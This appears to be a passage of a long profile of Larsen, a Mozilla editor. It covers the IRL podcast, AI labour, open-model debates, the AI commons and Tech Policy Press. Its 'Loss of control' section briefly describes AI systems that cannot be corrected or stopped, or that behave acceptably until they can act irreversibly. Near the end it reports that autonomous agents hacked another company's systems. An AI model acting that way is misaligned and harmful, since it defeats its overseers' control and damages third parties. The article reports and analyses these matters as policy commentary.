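Krista Pawloski's account suggests that direct contact may not be enough. She worked full time on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Mozilla's 2022 compilation had cited research on the median hourly wage there, which *Top challenge to internet health is AI power disparity and harm* (Fernandez, 2022) gives as $2.83. Customers could reject a large batch of work without giving a reason, and a worker's rating could then fall so far that they got no more jobs. Pawloski's group, Turkopticon, collected a few thousand signatures and took a worker to meet Amazon. According to Pawloski, Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair but said it could not remove them from workers' records.

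The episode presented Karya, an Indian data company, as an alternative. Its co-founder Safiya Husain said that it guaranteed workers about $5 an hour, some 20 times the local minimum wage, and still made a margin of 30 to 40%. When Karya resold a dataset, it paid the contributors again. These are the company's own figures, and the repeat payments had reached only "a couple hundred" of more than 30,000 workers, or less than 1%. They suggest that very low pay is a choice, at least for some kinds of data, but not that competitors will choose differently. Mercy Mutemi, a Kenyan lawyer who had represented close to 200 data workers, thought that companies would always look for more profit at lower cost, so regulation had to come first. Husain also wanted legally binding rules on sharing the money from resales.

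Neither Sama nor OpenAI replies to Mathenge in the episode, and no delivery company speaks in the episode about gig workers. This is a weakness in a series that was partly about getting companies to answer questions. Listeners can't tell which facts the companies would dispute.

The guests disagreed more in the season's opening episode. Mozilla's *With AIs Wide Open* (2023) was about whether developers should release large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, for anyone to use and change. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, worried about people using open models for disinformation. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist and Mozilla adviser, wanted openness because outsiders need to audit the huge collections of internet text and images that companies train their models on. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thought open source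 communities were key to ethical and sustainable AI. Another guest, Andriy Mulyar, had founded the start-up behind GPT4All, a chatbot that runs offline on a user's own computer.

Harris's and Birhane's positions may have been compatible. A company could let auditors examine its training data without releasing the finished model to everyone, which would give Birhane much of what she asked for. That would not help Mulyar, whose product depends on having the model itself.

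The third episode, on unproven AI systems in public life, was the most difficult for the team. According to *IRL*, Mozilla's Shorty Awards entry, the team rewrote the episode "until the final minutes" because the news about driverless cars in San Francisco kept changing. The other two episodes were about speech technology for languages such as Māori and Kiswahili, and about artists' consent to the use of their work.

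Season 6 of IRL won the 2023 Webby Award for technology podcasts. Webby Awards' *IRL* also lists a nomination for public service and activism, and names Larsen as editor. The season also won a silver Shorty Impact Award and that competition's audience honour, for which Mozilla had asked its listeners to vote. Season 7 won a gold honour and an audience honour for science and technology podcasts at the 2024 Shorty Awards, and IRL was a Webby honoree for best series the same year. Mozilla's *About IRL* also lists a silver Anthem Award for responsible technology, but it is unclear which season the award was for, because the nomination came in December 2023, after season 7 had ended.

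Mozilla told the Shorty judges that the IRL podcast as a whole had close to four million downloads. It also said the podcast had helped it co-host a policy event in Washington with people from Congress and the White House. Neither shows whether listening to the podcast changed what any AI builder did.

### Larsen on power and accountability

Larsen gave her fullest account of her views on AI in the August 2022 Practical AI interview, alongside Todd. She thought the "mystique around AI" served people who use it to exert power. If a system looks like magic, the people it affects don't ask how it works or whether someone could have built it differently. She wanted to bring AI "down to the ground level", where people who weren't engineers could discuss it. She told Fernandez, who interviewed her for the technology site TechRepublic, that people should reject the idea that only data scientists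 can have an opinion about AI.

This affected how the team wrote. Todd recalled that while they were working on the first scripts, Larsen told her that they didn't like to say "AI does this", because people had made the decisions. Todd said the remark "blew my mind". IRL had already made a similar point, that bias was never something "the algorithm did", in the description of a season 2 episode. The 2022 edition did not always follow Larsen's rule. The compilation includes the sentence "AI is sending people to jail and getting it wrong", which leaves out the police, judges and companies involved.

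It is a good rule for journalists, and it works well for a courier's suspension, since somebody at the company set the 50-minute limit. It is less accurate for machine learning. Todd explained the rule by saying that people program AI to do what it does. But developers of a language model do not write its answers. They choose the data and the training method, and the model can then behave in ways none of them intended or foresaw. They are still responsible for releasing it, but a script that names only the people may leave listeners thinking that the developers understand and control the model more than they do.

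Larsen's other main argument was that someone whom an AI system is harming knows something about it that its developers may not. Builders therefore needed some way to hear from such people, perhaps a helpline. The Shipt case supports her, but it also shows that using this knowledge can take a lot of work. The workers knew what they had been paid, but it took a researcher, a piece of software and hundreds of screenshots to turn that into a finding about the formula.

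Todd then admitted to using Amazon and Uber Eats while trying not to think too hard about it. Larsen answered that it "shouldn't be on the end user" to sort this out, and that responsibility had to be joint. In 2016 she had called protecting the web everyone's civic duty, but by 2022 she was more specific about what companies and governments should do. She told Fernandez that regulation was good for both businesses and consumers, that builders should consider ethics from the start, and that AI research needed funding sources other than big tech.

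She used sharper language the next year in Mozilla's (2023) announcement of season 7. She said people too often seemed to have lost control of the internet to large technology and data companies, and now to "Big AI" as well. She saw the guests as taking some of that power back. She returned to Practical AI in November 2023, this time on her own, and the show introduced the conversation with her "Big AI" remark.

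### Loss of control

Larsen meant that people had lost control to companies. In AI safety research, "loss of control" usually refers instead to the risk that highly capable AI systems might pursue goals their developers did not intend, and that nobody could correct or stop them. The two seasons barely cover this risk. When Practical AI's host, Daniel Whitenack, asked whether "Terminator" scenarios distracted people from actual harms, Larsen said that the team didn't want to get into robots and that the future it had in mind was "more like you and me real-life".

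That was an ordinary editorial choice in July 2022, but it needed more of a defence by October 2023. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. None of the descriptions of season 7's five episodes mentions the subject.

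Mozilla's prize entry contains a short reply: "We look to the future, by tending to the present." Laura Nolan gave a better one in *The Tech We Won't Build* (2022), the first episode of season 6. Nolan was a technical lead at Google in Dublin when she learned in 2017 that her team would have to support Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to recognise people and objects in drone footage. She and many others objected inside the company, and about 4,000 employees signed a petition. Nolan resigned, and Google withdrew from the project. She went on to campaign against weapons that can open fire without a human decision. She argued that if people can't agree not to automate the most dangerous decisions, there is little hope of using AI well for job applications or welfare benefits.

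Her argument also works in reverse, since a society that can't make a delivery company explain a suspension will probably not do better with a far more capable system. Whistleblower protection, access for outside auditors and a right to contest decisions help against both kinds of danger. Sneha Revanur of the campaign group Encode Justice made a similar argument in the Future of Life Institute interview *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI*, whose topics include the "illusory divide" between AI ethics and AI safety.

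This is a good but limited reply, because Larsen's method starts from people who have already suffered harm and can describe it. The method works for a pay formula, which a company can correct next month, but much less well for a system that behaves acceptably until it has the chance to do something irreversible. This limitation mattered less in 2022, when the compilation's main example of a language model was GPT-3, which mostly produced text on request. It is more serious in 2026 because the strongest models now work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

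The divide is partly real. People who mainly fear that a few companies control AI have good reason to want open models, which let outsiders build alternatives, as Mulyar did. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so those who mainly fear that a model could do great damage in anyone's hands have good reason to want it kept closed. Harris raised a version of this second worry about disinformation. Satisfying both groups gets harder as models become more capable.

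## Leaving Mozilla and joining Tech Policy Press, 2024 to 2026

Season 7 of IRL was the last that Larsen edited. When it ended, Mozilla had not published an Internet Health Report for more than a year. In 2024, Nabiha Syed became executive director of the Mozilla Foundation.

### The Mozilla Foundation's cuts

On 1 July 2024, Syed took charge of the foundation's programmes, which cost about $30 million a year. Her first task, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Growing our movement and growing Mozilla to shape the AI era*, was to strengthen the foundation's work on trustworthy AI. On 30 October she told staff by email that the foundation was closing its advocacy and global programs divisions. About 30% of the staff would lose their jobs. Mozilla would not say how many people that was, but SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla’s open internet advocacy efforts falter* (2024) estimated 36, assuming a staff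 of about 120.

Syed blamed a "relentless onslaught of change" in technology and the wider world, according to an email quoted in Tech.co's *Mozilla Foundation Makes Lay Offs for Second Time in 2024* (2024). She wrote that the time required "laser focus", which sometimes meant giving up excellent work. These were reasons to have fewer priorities, and they would have fitted almost any choice of cuts. Rob Enderle, an industry analyst, gave SiliconANGLE a financial explanation. Mozilla depended on Google's payments to be the default search engine in Firefox, and he thought the cuts would help it survive longer.

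News reports presented the closures as the end of Mozilla's advocacy. Brandon Borrman, Mozilla's vice president of communications, denied this in Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024), saying that advocacy was "still a central tenet" of the foundation's work and that the foundation was revisiting its approach. *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (Darmody, 2024) reports that he also acknowledged the foundation was ending some of the work it had historically pursued. A foundation can campaign without a separate advocacy division, though probably not as much.

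The closure of global programs mattered most for Larsen's team. J. Bob Alotta, IRL's executive producer, had headed that division, and Mozilla's wiki page on the *Internet Health Report* names Alotta and Kasia Odrozek as the leaders of the "onetime Insights team". The cuts made the report's return less likely, but they do not explain why it had stopped appearing, since the last edition was already more than two years old. On 15 January 2025, an editor of the wiki page noted that the report "has been discontinued".

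IRL continued without the old team. The foundation made a four-episode eighth season with PRX, an American public media organisation, and Bridget Todd hosted again. The season began on 17 June 2025. Mozilla's *Season 8* (2025) lists episodes on dating apps, the privacy of brain data, surveillance in Chicago and the environmental cost of AI. The publicity focused on AI already in use rather than fears of AI "becoming too intelligent in the future". The two seasons Larsen edited had taken the same approach.

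That October the foundation started a magazine, *Nothing Personal*, led by the journalist Bourree Lam. The Mozilla Foundation (2025) promised a long article every month, privacy reviews of products, and a satirical advice column edited with help from The Onion. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Nothing Personal* lists IRL among the projects the magazine brings together. The magazine is for Gen Z and millennial readers, whereas the Internet Health Report was increasingly aimed at people who build technology or make policy. The magazine may well reach more people, but it doesn't replace a regular compilation of data that researchers and teachers could use.

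Larsen left Mozilla in 2025, according to Hendrix. In late May, re:publica said she had been lead editor there "until recently", so she probably left between January and May. Neither gives a reason. Mozilla's author page still lists her as editor of the Internet Health Report, but the page is out of date, with its newest item from October 2023.

### Who would look after an AI commons?

On 26 May 2025 Larsen took part in a re:publica panel on "governing and sustaining the AI commons" with Ramya Chandrasekhar, Michelle Thorne and Daniel Brumund. A commons is a resource that a community uses and looks after together, such as a pasture or an irrigation system. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people would ruin any such resource, because each person gains by taking more while everyone shares the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that many communities avoid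 this by agreeing on limits, watching one another and punishing those who break the rules.

The Internet Governance Forum's *Data and AI Commons* (2025) explains that the shared resources in an AI commons are datasets, models and methods. Hardin's tragedy of the commons takes a different form here, because copying a dataset doesn't use it up. The greater danger is that people stop contributing when companies profit from their work and leave them to pay for its upkeep.

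The panel started from the accusation in re:publica's *Governing and sustaining the AI Commons* (2025) that big technology companies take data and cultural works from the open web without helping to maintain them, and offer one model for everybody. Some creators had responded by restricting the use of their work, which may be fair to them but also keeps the material from small public projects that would have used it well. The panel description's strongest language, such as "digital colonialism", introduces the panel as a whole and is not necessarily Larsen's.

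The proposed alternative was a "federated" AI commons. In a federated system, separate groups usually keep control of their own data or models and connect them under shared rules. For example, a community that had recorded its own language might let a university train a speech model on the recordings but refuse an advertising company. The panel's subtitle, "Finding models to pass the pilot phase", refers to the difficulty of keeping such projects going. A grant can pay for the first recordings, but somebody has to keep paying for storage and computing and check whether companies are following the rules.

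*AI as commons*, an essay in Internet Policy Review, cites free software as a warning. Volunteers built much of it out of idealism, large companies built their businesses on it, and many contributors never profited directly. The essay is less convincing when it presents an experiment by the YouTuber PewDiePie as proof that community-controlled AI is already viable without enormous computing power. Running a model is much cheaper than training one, and communities that can't afford training will depend on models that others, often companies, choose to release.

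### The Open Knowledge Foundation

Larsen was soon working on the same subject for the Open Knowledge Foundation, a nonprofit that has promoted open data for two decades. On 8 July 2025, the foundation presented a draft study of data commons at an online summit. *Relive The Tech People Want Summit 2025* (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2025) lists Larsen as the study's editor and co-author. The May 2026 version, *Towards a Sustainable Data Commons Ecosystem*, names only Méndez de Andés and Sonmez on its title page, so Larsen's part was probably mostly editing.

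Méndez de Andés and Sonmez write that openness online "is in crisis" because technology companies extract digital content regardless of its licence or copyright status. They want people to decide democratically how others may use data, instead of publishing it for anyone to take. If companies ignore licence conditions, the Creative Commons licences that Larsen once promoted at openDemocracy offer little protection. But a commons also offers little protection unless it can enforce its rules, and a volunteer group is unlikely to win a lawsuit against a company that can spend far more on lawyers.

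That September the foundation published a field guide for people who build technology in the public interest. Larsen edited it, and Constanza Figueroa Bustos illustrated it. According to Open Knowledge Foundation's *Our new field guide* (2025), the guide contains eight questions to ask before building anything, from "Who are we building this for?" to "Who will maintain it?" Much of the advice comes from the foundation's own mistakes. The first version of its Open Data Editor, a free program that finds errors in datasets, was too complex and had little to do with what its community needed, so the developers redesigned it with users.

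The guide's main message is to "slow down, build smaller, and listen more". It addresses the team about to write the code, so it shows more clearly than Mozilla's 2019 report who can decide not to build something. It offers less to people who must live with a system somebody else built.

Larsen's largest known role at the foundation was AI Literacy Lead of its AI Learning Labs, which began in April 2026 with money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The Labs work with a few organisations, typically for a couple of months each. They agree on a question together, the foundation finds people in its network who know about it, and someone close to the organisation investigates further or builds a prototype. Each project must also produce something others can learn from.

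Open Knowledge Foundation's *AI Learning Labs* describes four pilots. One is a climate chatbot that answers from literature its makers approved in advance. Another, with the governments of Brazil and Uruguay, lets people question public data in ordinary language and trace each answer to the dataset. A third is preparing teaching material on AI in peace mediation. The fourth is with a research association in Guatemala that holds 40 years of material from social movements and indigenous communities. Renata Ávila, the foundation's chief executive, said that the facts in small archives like this one are missing when young people ask an AI system about local history.

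In the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Introducing OKFN's AI Learning Labs* (2026), Larsen said that people "are often shy or hesitant to discuss AI" because they fear they don't fully understand it. She wanted them to have somewhere to talk openly about their worries and hopes. The Labs continued her campaign against the "mystique" of AI. They started with organisations that were curious and "a little scared" and let them try the tools, whereas IRL had usually started with people whom a system had treated badly.

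Ávila defended that order. She said many learning resources were either marketing or went straight to the risks, and that people found it hard to discuss ethics in the abstract before they had tested anything. She had chosen organisations with few staff, old software and unreliable internet because companies tend to design AI for users who have none of those problems. An archive can learn by experiment whether a chatbot misreports its documents, but not as easily whether uploading them was safe, and records of social movements may name people whom exposure could still harm. Such an organisation needs to discuss at least some of the risks before its first test.

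### Managing editor at Tech Policy Press

Tech Policy Press announced on 26 August 2026 that Larsen had joined as managing editor. Justin Hendrix, its chief executive and editor, founded it with Bryan Jones, who chairs the board. It publishes reporting, analysis and opinion on subjects such as platform power, surveillance, labour and elections, as well as a podcast and a Sunday newsletter. Tech Policy Press' *About Us* gives its aim as advancing "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy".

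The founders and small donors paid for Tech Policy Press at first. Foundations now provide most of the money, and readers also donate. In 2025 the foundations included Ford, MacArthur, Knight and the Omidyar Network. Tech Policy Press' *Help us build a pro-democracy movement for tech and tech policy* rules out business sponsorship, but the publication has accepted charitable donations from DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. The publication says donors have no influence over editorial decisions, and acknowledges that some contributors work for organisations with the same funders. Publishing the donors' names lets readers check for conflicts of interest, but does less to address the risk that people who depend on the same few foundations come to share the same assumptions.

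Hendrix wrote that Larsen would work closely with him, deputy editor Ramsha Jahangir, the staff and an international group of fellows, and help strengthen ties with readers and contributors around the world. He did not list her duties, but the publication's rules give a good idea of them. Most outside authors send a finished draft of 800 to 1,500 words. The editors decide whether to accept it, then edit it for accuracy, clarity, style and length. They ask authors to explain technical terms and not to call the United States "here", and they reject articles written substantially by generative AI.

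Some of this resembles Larsen's work at Global Voices. But Global Voices rarely turned down a story, while Tech Policy Press receives far more drafts than it can publish, according to its *Contributor Guidelines*. It also doesn't pay contributors, which favours people who already have a salary from a university or campaign group and makes it harder to find the overlooked voices the publication wants. Its fellowships and occasional commissions may help correct this.

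### The debate in autumn 2026

Within three weeks of the announcement, Tech Policy Press was covering a dispute about whether to slow AI development, a subject close to the one that IRL had largely left out. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Hendrix (2026) described the proposals in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and democracies would agree on safety standards and limits and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

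David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, supported companies that wanted to slow down but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also questioned whether METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was independent of Anthropic. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute worried that the crisis would lead to box-ticking certificates instead of real oversight.

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread*, agreed with Sacks that the companies could act alone, and called their leaders' talk of catastrophe "a misdirection play" to avoid regulating themselves and to delay government rules. He argued that the way to prepare for extreme dangers was to introduce safeguards against current ones, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and that Congress should turn effective measures into law. This is close to IRL's approach, but it is Barrett's opinion and does not show what Larsen thinks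 now.

Barrett is right that Anthropic can slow its own work without anyone's permission. But if its competitors carry on, the main effect may be that one of them takes the lead, which is a good reason to want common rules as well. His suspicion of the executives' motives is also weak evidence about the size of the danger. He mentions that in July OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked into another company's systems, which is alarming whether or not anyone profits from talking about it.

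After the US midterm elections in November, the researcher Alice Marwick (2026) argued in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* that curbing the power of technology companies had been a major concern for voters. She pointed to winning candidates who had campaigned against data centres, though voters may have chosen them for other reasons, including the cost of living, which she also mentions. The local ballot measures to restrict data centres, which passed overwhelmingly, are better evidence because people voted on that question alone.

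Marwick's priorities were regulators with more capacity, a comprehensive privacy law and a requirement that companies give researchers access to data. Such a requirement would have helped Larsen's team at Mozilla report on YouTube.
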